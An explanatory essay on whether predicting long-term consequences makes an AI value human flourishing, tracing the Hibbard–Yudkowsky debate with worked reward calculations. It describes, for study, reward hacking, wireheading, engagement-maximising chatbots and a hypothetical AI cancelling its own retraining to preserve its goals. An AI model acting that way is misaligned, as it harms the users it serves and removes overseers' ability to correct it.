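# Whether predicting long-term consequences is enough to make an AI value human flourishing

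## What it means to predict an outcome, to value it, and to flourish

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose actions by predicting their consequences. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much predicting well helps a system act well. In 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that a machine that foresaw the long-term effects of its behaviour, and was rewarded for human happiness, would promote good lives rather than drug people or just try to make them smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the risks of advanced AI, and others replied that better prediction helps a system pursue whatever goal it already has but does not determine that goal. The dispute uses terms from both computer science and moral philosophy.

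### The parts of an agent

An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them: a chess program, a warehouse robot, a chatbot that can book flights. The textbook picture divides it into three parts. The world model predicts what will follow from each possible action. The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and so it determines which predicted future the agent prefers. The planner compares the available actions and picks the one with the highest expected total reward. As a formula:

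> best action = the a that maximises Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s | a) · R(s)

Here a is an action together with the plan that follows it, s is a possible state of the world, and t is the number of steps into the future. The predictive part is P(sₜ = s | a), the probability that the world will be in state s after t steps if the agent takes a. R(s), the reward for that state, represents value. Multiplying the two and summing over all states gives the expected reward at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

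*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the same kind of agent using separate symbols for its beliefs about what it will observe (ρ), the utility it assigns (u), and the discount (w). On paper, an engineer can replace u and leave ρ alone, which yields an agent that makes the same forecasts but acts differently. The two are still connected in the design the paper proposes, because the agent computes utility from its learned model of the world rather than from raw observation. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs. When they are out of sight in the kitchen, he judges their contentment from his mental picture of the house. So an agent whose utility function scores happiness needs a model good enough to identify who is happy.

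The term "world model" is also used more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This includes video generators and simulators. It arguably also includes the large language models behind chatbots, because they learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their training texts describe many actions and their consequences.

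Some agents have no explicit model and learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent, with or without an explicit model, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The recovered model describes how the world moves from state to state, which is P in the formula, but does not include R.

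Work on world models tends to take the reward function, R, as given. Zhu does so explicitly, noting in a footnote that designing a suitable reward function is an engineering problem in its own right. That design can go wrong even in simple settings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which developers trained an agent to maximise its score. The agent steered in circles, ran up a high score and never finished the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers wanted. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a reward function in a way its designers did not intend.

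The three-part picture is an idealisation. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the mathematical distinction between prediction and steering but warns against expecting a real AI to have a separate module for each. Predicting the physical world well can require designing experiments and changing course partway through, which is a kind of planning.

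### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that larger rewards come more often. The field's term "value function" causes confusion because it refers to a prediction of the total reward still to come from a given state. That prediction improves with experience, but the reward itself comes from a rule that the designers fixed beforehand.

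Rewards often arrive long after the actions that caused them. A chess player may lose at move sixty because of a pawn push at move twelve. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is the problem of temporal credit assignment, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces to Marvin Minsky in 1961. According to the survey, feedback in most real decisions is late and noisy and gives little hint of its cause, so it is hard to tell luck from a good decision. A world model helps because it represents what led to what, and Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, used one for this purpose in his plan for machines that serve human happiness.

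How much an AI discounts future rewards can change its choice even when its forecasts stay the same. Suppose a chatbot's reward function scores the happiness of a lonely user, and the chatbot can either keep her talking tonight or encourage her to try a local choir. Keeping her talking is worth 5 points tonight and nothing afterwards. Encouraging her to try the choir is worth 1 point tonight and 10 points thirty evenings from now, when she has made friends there. With a discount factor of 0.9 per evening, the 10 points shrink to about 0.4, so the choir option totals 1.4 and the chatbot keeps her talking. With a discount factor of 0.99, they shrink only to 7.4, so the choir option totals 8.4 and the chatbot recommends it.

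If the reward function scores minutes of conversation instead of happiness, the choir option scores lower at either discount factor. The gap is larger at 0.99 because a far-sighted agent counts all the future evenings she will spend singing instead of using the app.

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. For a chess program, winning is the final goal and capturing pieces is instrumental. A designer who rewarded captures directly might get a program that takes pieces but loses games. It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior which kind of goal it has. A chatbot that cheers its user up because cheerful users talk for longer will usually behave just like one whose final goal is her happiness, but the two will behave differently when she would be better off logging out.

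Chatbots acquire much of their manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people, rate highly. Usually, people read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second model to predict those marks, and use its predictions as the reward, R in the formula, while they train the chatbot further. This second model therefore predicts approval, which raters usually give just after reading an answer, before it has had any consequences. The training shapes the chatbot's habits without giving it a reward function to consult, so experiments are needed to find out what the finished chatbot pursues, if anything.

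### Four things an agent might serve

Even if engineers could write any reward function and the agent would faithfully maximise it, they would still have to decide what it should reward. Gabriel distinguishes six candidates: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests or well-being, and moral values. Four targets matter most to the question of whether prediction suffices.

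Stated preferences are what a person says they want, including ratings and requests. They cover the first two items on Gabriel's list.

Revealed preferences are the preferences inferred from a person's choices. Economists came to favour them because choices, unlike pleasure, can be observed. They have known faults as a guide to what is good for a person. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, addicts choose what harms them, and deprived people learn to want little.

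Stated and revealed preferences differ even in a laboratory. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. A language model correctly predicted an average of 74% of each person's later choices when it saw only the earlier choices, and 71% when it saw only the written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The small gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words, because instructions that an AI wrote did about as well as the choices. Ellis and Huang scored both methods against what people chose next, so the experiment doesn't measure whether those choices were good for them.

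Informed preferences are what a person would want with full knowledge and careful thought. The entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for them with an orphan raised to be a monk. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. What he says he wants matches what he chooses, but he may be mistaken in both.

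Flourishing is a life that goes well for the person who lives it, on whatever account of a good life is correct. Philosophers more often say "well-being", and they usually sort the accounts into three:

- According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it.
- According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, or, in stricter versions, the desires they would have if informed.
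- According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person, and their goodness does not consist merely in pleasure or in satisfied desire.

Informed preference and flourishing are nearly the same on the stricter desire theories, but they can differ on the other two. The standard test case, which John Rawls made famous, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is therefore the best life for her, while others think the example proves that a fully informed person can want a poor life.

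An AI can also treat all three kinds of preference as evidence rather than as targets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful proxies for those things but not what an AI should ultimately aim at. The sixth item on Gabriel's list, moral values, extends beyond any one person's good to fairness and the claims of others, so it does not apply in the simplest case, with one person and one machine.

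### One user, every evening

After dinner, the lonely woman from the earlier example asks the chatbot for half an hour of company, and she gives the conversation five stars. That is her stated preference. Most nights she stays until one in the morning, so her revealed preference is closer to four hours. If she could foresee a year with the choir and a year of long nights with the chatbot, she might choose choir on Thursdays and a short chat on weekdays, or she might keep the chatbot because being with people tires her. What would make her life go well is a separate question, and the answer depends on the account of well-being. A hedonist would weigh her pleasant hours against her unpleasant ones. On an objective list account that includes friendship, a year without friends lacks something even if she never misses them.

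At half past nine, an agent serving the first target would end the conversation as agreed, while one serving the second would continue it. An agent serving the third or fourth would need to know what another year of such evenings leads to, and the evidence on that is limited.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking with chatbot characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The links are weak. Together, they associate a one-standard-deviation difference in the intensity of chatbot use with a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The causation may also run in the other direction, since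 someone whose social life is shrinking has more reason to use the app.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people, but the trial had no chatbot-free group, so the season could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to use it, however, so this is also only a correlation. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, far less than four hours a night.

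Nobody can yet say with confidence how this woman's evenings will affect her. A much better world model could, which makes it attractive to treat prediction as the central problem. Doing so treats three questions as one, though their answers can differ. The first is whether good prediction produces the right goal, so that a system that became able to foresee her next ten years would therefore start to score those years by how well they go for her. The second is whether prediction reveals the right goal, so that someone who examined an accurate enough model of her could learn what is good for her and not only what she will do and say. The third is whether prediction moves a system to pursue that goal. A chatbot might keep talking to her until one in the morning even if it correctly predicted that doing so would leave her lonelier next winter.

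## The case that predicting long-term effects is enough

Hibbard would have expected a truly intelligent machine, rewarded for human happiness, to consider the lonely woman's next winter. He developed his argument between 2001 and 2008, in a handful of papers and in long exchanges on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list about superintelligence. He stated it most compactly in a message of 30 May 2003 in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked.) In that message, Hibbard (2003) answered Yudkowsky's objection that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could earn its reward by drugging people or by replacing them with tiny mannequins.

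Hibbard began with a definition. "The essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world", he wrote, and a mind uses this model to predict the long-term effect of its behaviour on its values. A system that simply grabs the nearest reward has, on this definition, nothing to do with intelligence. With the steps that his other writings supply, the argument runs as follows:

1. Designers build a machine that receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
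2. To learn well in the real world, the machine must solve the credit assignment problem and trace people's later happiness or unhappiness back to its own actions.
3. Solving that problem requires a simulation of the world.
4. An accurate simulation will show that lasting happiness comes from such things as family, health, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that addiction and loneliness destroy it.
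5. The machine will therefore promote good lives and will not hand out drugs.

### The value that the designers supply

The first step comes from Hibbard (2001), *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, but Hibbard thought that no set of laws could control a very intelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the results into more powerful machines as innate values. The powerful machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would serve as values too, along with predictions of things like health and wealth.

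The plan therefore included prediction from the start, but the designers gave the machine its values rather than leaving it to discover them.

Hibbard chose happiness for a practical reason. In a message of 26 May 2003, he argued that a phrase like "universal altruism" means nothing to a machine until it has learned a great deal about the world, and that the machine needs values in order to learn anything. It could start with smiles and tones of voice, which he thought current or near-future technology could recognise. He also expected human values to keep changing. A machine that values people's happiness would follow those changes, unlike one that values a fixed list of goods.

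Yudkowsky pointed out in an earlier SL4 thread, *FAI and SSSM*, that some people want things other than happiness. Hibbard (2002) replied that achieving goals makes people happy. This is often true, but not of goals whose outcome a person never learns, such as a mother's wish that her children do well after her death.

### Why learning needs a simulation

Hibbard explained the second and third steps most clearly in a 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*. Animal brains have a known mechanism for linking an action to its reward, but it works only when the delay between them is short and predictable, and in life it is often neither. Hibbard suggested that brains get around this by simulating events. A chess player can picture a sacrifice and the checkmate it leads to within a few seconds, even if the moves themselves would take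 an hour. The short-delay mechanism can then link the imagined sacrifice to the imagined checkmate. Hibbard also identified this simulator with consciousness, which is much more speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

In December 2002, Hibbard used this account to answer Yudkowsky, who had argued that a simple reinforcement learner would switch off its own reinforcement system once it could modify itself. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was picturing a learner with no simulation. He said that in a learner with one, planning and reasoning about goals would emerge from reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in the same thread that he had assumed a simulation all along and did not see what difference it made.

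In his next message, Hibbard conceded that solving credit assignment "merely" enables the system to predict how the behaviours it is considering will affect its values, and that the protection came from making those values depend on human happiness. He added that a system able to make such predictions would also refrain from altering itself in ways that harmed its values, just as a mother would not agree to have her brain changed so that she stopped loving her children.

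The third step was open to doubt at the time because some programs learn without an explicit model of the world. It looks stronger now because *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved that sufficiently capable agents must have learned one anyway.

The simulation needs its own reward. In a 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard proposed that accuracy of prediction should reinforce the processes that build the model, and that human happiness alone should reinforce what the machine does in the world. But a machine that valued accuracy might take computers and electricity that people need. In his 2005 paper, Hibbard therefore added a rule that the machine should expand its computing resources only when it predicts that the extra accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness.

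### What the simulation is supposed to show

Most of the argument's moral content is in the fourth step. According to the message of 30 May 2003, an intelligent mind's model will equate human happiness with a loving family life, adequate food and shelter, exercise, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends. It will equate unhappiness with abusive relationships, loneliness, homelessness, hunger, lack of freedom, poor health and drug addiction. This is plausible as a set of predictions about most people, and a machine with enough data could check it.

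Hibbard supported the step with an example from his own life. He takes pleasure in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, which he calls a simple, grounded value, yet his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example supports the step only if the sound is all he values. If he also cares about his wife, he would reject the tape recording because it isn't her, however well or badly he could predict the future.

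His other example is a baby, who at first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns more about her, those simple values become connected to a much richer set. In a message of 11 May 2003, Hibbard proposed that an AI should likewise start with simple measures of happiness. Learning would then develop these into a model of long-term happiness with many "derived values" attached.

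Suppose a machine's desire for friendship is derived from its reward for producing smiles. Friendship is then an instrumental goal, and the machine will drop it if it finds an easier way to produce smiles. A child's love for her mother seems different, because it lasts long after she can get milk elsewhere. If learning can turn a means into something a mind wants for its own sake, the analogy is strong, but that change is a further process that prediction alone does not explain.

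### A drug and a walk

A small calculation shows how much foresight can achieve. Suppose a machine's reward is one man's happiness, measured in points each day. The machine can give him a drug that adds 10 points on the first day and subtracts 1 on each of the next 30, or it can arrange a daily walk with a friend that adds 1 point on each of the 31 days. It predicts the effects of both perfectly.

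| What the machine counts | Drug | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| The first day only | 10 | 1 |
| All 31 days, equally | −20 | 31 |
| All 31 days, with a discount factor of 0.5 | about 9 | about 2 |

The first two rows illustrate Hibbard's argument. A machine that predicts one day ahead chooses the drug, and one that predicts a month ahead chooses the walk, although both have the same reward function. Predicting six days ahead is enough to change the choice, because the drug leads by 6 points to 5 after five days, but the walk leads by 6 to 5 after six.

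Addiction takes longer to show up. Suppose the machine gives the man a dose every day, and each dose takes away one point on each of the following 30 days. Daily doses have a higher running total than daily walks for the first 18 days, and the totals are equal on day 19. By day 31, the total for doses is −155. So a machine that looked only two weeks ahead would turn the man into an addict, and better foresight would prevent that.

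The third row works against Hibbard. With a discount factor of 0.5, each day counts half as much as the day before it:

> Drug: 10 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … + 0.5³⁰) ≈ 10 − 1 = 9
>
> Walk: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … + 0.5³⁰ ≈ 2

The single dose again scores higher on the same forecasts, for the same reason that the chatbot with the lower discount factor kept its lonely user talking. With these numbers, the walk scores higher only if the discount factor is above about 0.82. The weight a machine puts on the future is therefore separate from its predictions, and improving its world model will not correct it.

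Hibbard recognised this. In his 2004 paper, he describes the balance between short and long term as a parameter of the learning algorithm and insists that powerful machines must weight long-term happiness heavily. His 2005 paper lists the discount rate separately from the simulation model. The last version of his proposal, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), treats the discount rate and the basic values as choices for the designers.

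The 2008 paper also remarks that people who ignore the future generally strike others as not very intelligent. Someone could go further and make patience part of the definition of intelligence, so that a machine that chose the drug would be unintelligent however good its forecasts were. But engineers would still have to make the machine patient, and an impatient but otherwise very capable machine could still do a lot of harm.

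### From pleasure to life satisfaction

The drug in the table scores lower than the walk because it causes a hangover. Suppose a drug adds 2 points every day for life and has no bad effects, while the walk still adds 1. The drug now scores higher over any number of days and at any discount factor, so predicting further ahead would not change the choice.

Hibbard proposed changing what the machine values. In 2005 he wrote that machines should serve "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". He took the distinction partly from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who had reviewed research on hedonic well-being (pleasure) and eudaimonic well-being (closer to living a full and meaningful life). He also used Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", the observation that people find happiness by having a purpose outside their own pleasure, not by striving for immediate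 pleasure.

Hibbard used his own theory to explain Frankl's paradox. He thought pleasure-seekers fail because they give too much weight to the short term and predict poorly what will make them happy later. If so, a patient machine with a good model would favour friends and meaningful work even if it cared only about pleasure. That may hold for most people and most of the pleasures available to them now, but it does not hold for a drug without a hangover, which a superintelligent machine might well be able to make.

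The point came up in June 2006 in another SL4 thread, *Two draft papers*, when Robin Lee Powell suggested that the machine would leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not call that long-term life satisfaction, a phrase they use for people who are physically and socially active and have love, meaningful work and good conversation in their lives. He said the machine would recognise this too.

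That does exclude the drug, but through the reward function rather than through prediction. The predictor then has to work out how to bring about the kind of life the reward function describes. This is a large job, but it doesn't include deciding that such a life is better than permanent euphoria.

The proposal now depends heavily on how the machine recognises a satisfied person, and Hibbard changed his mind about that too. In 2001 he wanted to hard-wire this recognition. In the 2004 paper, one set of processes continually relearns what people and their happiness look like, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the human happiness that the first set recognises. Hibbard wanted the relearning because the world would keep changing, particularly once intelligent machines were changing it. When Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 scheme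 in a draft chapter, Hibbard asked him to address the newer versions, and two days later he rejected his earlier hard-wiring idea outright.

Relearning was also part of Hibbard's answer to the charge that the machine would fill the world with smiling dolls or tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it involves a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. This is a good reply to the worry that the machine would misperceive faces, but Yudkowsky's objection was that a machine could see the difference and still count both as happiness. On 15 June 2006 Hibbard accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and argued that it would learn to do so if it was rewarded for agreeing with people, though the designers would again have to supply that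 reward.

### How much each part contributes

Hibbard did not believe that a machine would come to care about people just by predicting well. *Reply to AIRisk* describes reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. In the message of 26 May 2003 he wrote more bluntly that "Values and intelligence are independent." He was answering the worry that a machine devoted to human happiness could be no more intelligent than humans, but the sentence is close to what his critics believed.

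Hibbard's politics relied on the same separation between prediction and values. He wanted governments to regulate the values of intelligent machines because he expected companies to build machines that valued profit, and armed forces to build machines that valued victory. Better predictions would not change those values. A machine that maximises sales of an addictive drug would learn that addicts are reliable customers from the same forecast that steers Hibbard's machine away from the drug.

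A machine that values human happiness also needs to predict long-term effects. If it could see only a day ahead, it would give people a drug that made them happy at first and hungover later. Hibbard's position is therefore strongest as a claim about values and prediction together: if designers start a machine with a rough but well-chosen value and a long time horizon, it will work out the details by predicting accurately. The machine would learn for itself that people need friends, or that one person is happiest in company and another alone, so designers would not have to specify these things. According to the message of 11 May 2003, designers need only ensure that the machine learns and reasons accurately, and should focus their safety work on its values.

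This helps a lot, because nobody could list everything that makes billions of different people happy. It also means the starting value has to be good enough for accurate prediction to improve on it. Better predictions would help an AI that values life satisfaction find better ways to help people live well, but they would help an AI that values smiles find better ways to produce smiles.

### Six conditions for a fair test

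By June 2006 Hibbard felt that his critics were attacking a weak version of his scheme. He asked Yudkowsky to show in general either that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness, meaning benevolence towards people. If Yudkowsky could only offer an example, Hibbard wanted it to be one in which the superintelligence meets six conditions:

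1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how to do so as humans evolve.
2. It counts people after their death as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines the happiness of many people in a way that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease their number. Averaging is one such way.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
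5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
6. It develops models of how humans interact and of how their interactions affect each person's happiness.

The fifth and sixth conditions describe the predictor, and the second, third and fourth describe the value. An example shows the effect of the conditions on the value. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 8 and −4, which average 4. If the machine kills the third person and stops counting him, the average rises to 8. If it has to keep counting him at a minimum score of −10, the average falls to 2. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

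The third condition rules out adding up everyone's happiness. Ten people with a score of 5 have a total of 50, while twenty people with a score of 3 have a total of 60, so a machine that maximised the total would choose the larger, less happy population. The fourth affects whom the machine helps. Suppose it can raise one person from −4 to −2 or another from 5 to 8. If all scores count equally, helping the second person adds more happiness, 3 points rather than 2. If negative scores count double, helping the first adds more, 4 points rather than 3.

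Even a perfect forecast of how each option would affect each person would not settle any of these choices. Hibbard made this point in the 2004 paper, where he called the details of the reinforcement values political issues for an educated and involved public to settle. He also saw that the choices have drawbacks. According to the 2005 paper, a machine that gives priority to the least happy might spend all its effort on a few people whom nothing can console, and fail to serve anyone else.

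The first condition covers both parts of the design, because the machine needs the perceptual skill to recognise a satisfied person and a standard for what counts as satisfied. Hibbard took that standard from people and wanted the machine to keep up with them as they changed. None of the six conditions forbids the machine from changing people itself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

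## The case that prediction leaves the goal open

Yudkowsky had been objecting to Hibbard's plan for almost ten years by the time of that concession. His early objections were about how a machine would treat its own learning system, and his later ones about what it would count as happiness. Throughout, he held that better forecasts do not improve the rule a machine uses to score them.

### A machine that freezes its own goals

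The objection of December 2002 was about a machine that can rewrite its own code. In Hibbard's design, reinforcement keeps adjusting what the machine aims at, since human happiness strengthens some goals and unhappiness weakens others. Yudkowsky reasoned as follows:

1. At any moment, the machine judges possible futures by the goals it has at that moment.
2. Its reinforcement system will change those goals.
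3. With different goals it would act differently, and the results would score worse by its present goals.
4. Removing the reinforcement system therefore scores better than keeping it, and a machine that is able to remove it will do so.

Suppose trainers have taught an AI that laughter means happiness, and they plan to teach it next month that nervous laughter doesn't count. The AI predicts that it will produce less laughter after the lesson, which is a loss by its present standard, so it cancels the lesson and its mistake about laughter becomes permanent. If it had been unable to predict this loss, it would have accepted the lesson.

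This is why Yudkowsky told Hibbard that solving the credit assignment problem "doesn't seem relevant". A simulation of the world helps the machine predict the results of its actions, including deleting part of itself, but the machine still evaluates those results by the goals it already has.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. If a machine's goal were the reinforcement signal itself, it would act to keep the signal running and might try to seize control of it. If its goal were to find out what makes people happy and bring that about, it would treat the lesson on nervous laughter as useful information. Yudkowsky thought that people have some of this flexibility, because they treat a moral argument as evidence about something outside their own heads. He objected to "flat" systems, which lack this extra layer.

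Hibbard's example of the mother who would not give up loving her children relies on the same tendency to protect present goals. That tendency preserves bad goals as well as good ones, so the outcome depends on which goals the machine has when it becomes able to protect them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity and says that agents with almost any final goal have reason to pursue it. He allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal if others could inspect its goals and would deal only with agents they could trust. People also accept changes to their goals fairly often. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

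### Where human kindness came from

In the same message, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that a machine would grow into caring about people as a baby grows into loving its mother. Human ancestors lived in groups whose members argued about each other's motives and were not very good at lying. He thought natural selection in those conditions produced both real altruism and a talent for finding altruistic excuses for selfish acts. A person who becomes knowledgeable or intelligent enough to see through the excuses is left with the real altruism.

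On this account, greater intelligence can make people kinder, but only because they had already evolved to be kind. A machine has no such history, and reinforcement alone would not produce human moral complexity in it, so its designers would have to transfer that complexity to it.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on all of it. A baby is born with a brain that develops lasting love in response to being fed and held. Designers who give a machine only a reward for smiles have not given it whatever produces that love in the baby.

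Yudkowsky also asked how the design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical error, and happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. He thought at the time that good consists of people getting what they want, however they choose to define it. But he added that he might be wrong, and he wanted a design that could survive that.

### A drug and a crowd of mannequins

The May 2003 exchange began as an argument about Hibbard's call for governments to regulate the values of intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world. He was more afraid of someone "getting the definitions *wrong*", so that the AI would do something its makers had not expected.

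Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name a specific regulation that a government could enforce. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10¹⁵ operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness in faces, voices and body language.

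Yudkowsky answered the same day, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply, that the rule would be satisfied by a euphoric drug, which he called "euphoride", or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI could not physically replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. A weak machine can get happy faces only by pleasing people, so tests on weak machines would not reveal the problem.

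Hibbard's answer, that an intelligent machine looks at long-term effects, does not work when a pleasure lasts. Suppose engineers could permanently stimulate the pleasure centres of a man's brain, adding 10 points to his happiness every day, while a daily walk with a friend still adds 1.

| Days counted | Stimulation | Walk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 31 | 310 | 31 | 279 |
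| 365 | 3,650 | 365 | 3,285 |

The further ahead the machine looks, the better the stimulation seems. Giving future rewards more weight has the same effect. Over an unlimited future, a discount factor of 0.5 gives totals of 20 for the stimulation and 2 for the alternative, while a discount factor of 0.99 gives 1,000 and 100.

Foresight can even cause the bad choice. Suppose that implanting the electrode requires an operation that lowers the man's total by 50 points on the first day. After five days the stimulation has a total of 0 and the walk has 5, so a machine that looks only five days ahead chooses the walk. After six days the totals are 10 and 6, and after 31 days they are 260 and 31. The same six-day foresight that led the machine to avoid the drug with the hangover now leads it to operate on the man.

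Unlike some hedonists, Hibbard and most other people would deny that the stimulated man has a good life. The machine might forecast everything they object to, including that the man stops seeing his children and has no interest in leaving his chair. These facts do not affect its choice because its reward function gives them no weight. A longer forecast doesn't rule out the mannequins either, because they will keep smiling.

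Hibbard also replied that this objection works against any grounded definition of values, meaning one tied to things a machine can observe. He thought the institute had avoided the objection only by leaving its own terms undefined, which would let an AI's makers interpret them however they liked. He had a point, since Yudkowsky had admitted on 10 May that his theory was incomplete and would eventually have to be stated entirely in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations. An objection that defeats every measurable target doesn't help anyone choose one, but it does count against Hibbard's expectation that intelligence would make up for the defects of a simple target.

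### Telling a smiley from a smile

The best-known version of the dispute began in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter about the risks of AI. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan to hard-wire AI to recognise happy expressions, and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be "fooled" by such pictures.

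Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to say the machine was "fooled". The word implies that the machine is stupid because it departs from what its programmers intended, but following their intentions may not be one of its goals. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so there is no separate reader who could look through the code, notice that the instructions are silly and reject them, though people tend to imagine one.

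In a longer message on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between discriminating and classifying. Discriminating between two pictures means noticing that they differ, which a trivial program can do by comparing them pixel by pixel. Classifying them means deciding which count as examples of something. A superintelligence would easily notice the difference between a smiley and a human smile, but it might still count both as examples of the same thing.

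He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he told more fully in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In that version, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorts another 100. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

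Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story, and it may not be true, but the logical point doesn't depend on whether it happened. If the army had wanted a weather detector, a network that learned to find tanks would have seemed just as stupid. Making the network larger would not have helped, because the tank rule and the weather rule fitted the photographs equally well.

A set of labels can leave many ways of sorting examples open. A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two pixels high has four pixels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures. Each picture either counts as an example or does not, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, the other six can still be sorted either way, so 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting fit all ten labels. For pictures 256 pixels wide and high, the case Yudkowsky describes, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures,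 and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number.

The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines which of the remaining rules it adopts. Suppose the positive training examples are human smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats and boats. "Smiling human" and "anything with an upturned mouth" both fit these examples, so the learner's bias determines what it does when it first encounters a molecular smiley face.

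In his last reply, on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out that people also learn from limited examples and agree well enough to understand each other. People clearly agree that a tiny smiley face is not a human being, and he expected a machine rewarded for agreement to learn this. That is reasonable for cases people have already thought about. His point also makes the number of possible rules less alarming, because a learner with roughly human biases would never consider most of them.

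Yudkowsky had two answers to this. One was that technology creates cases on which no consensus exists. *Magical Categories* uses the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so anyone labelling the pictures would have had no reason to think about what matters in her case.

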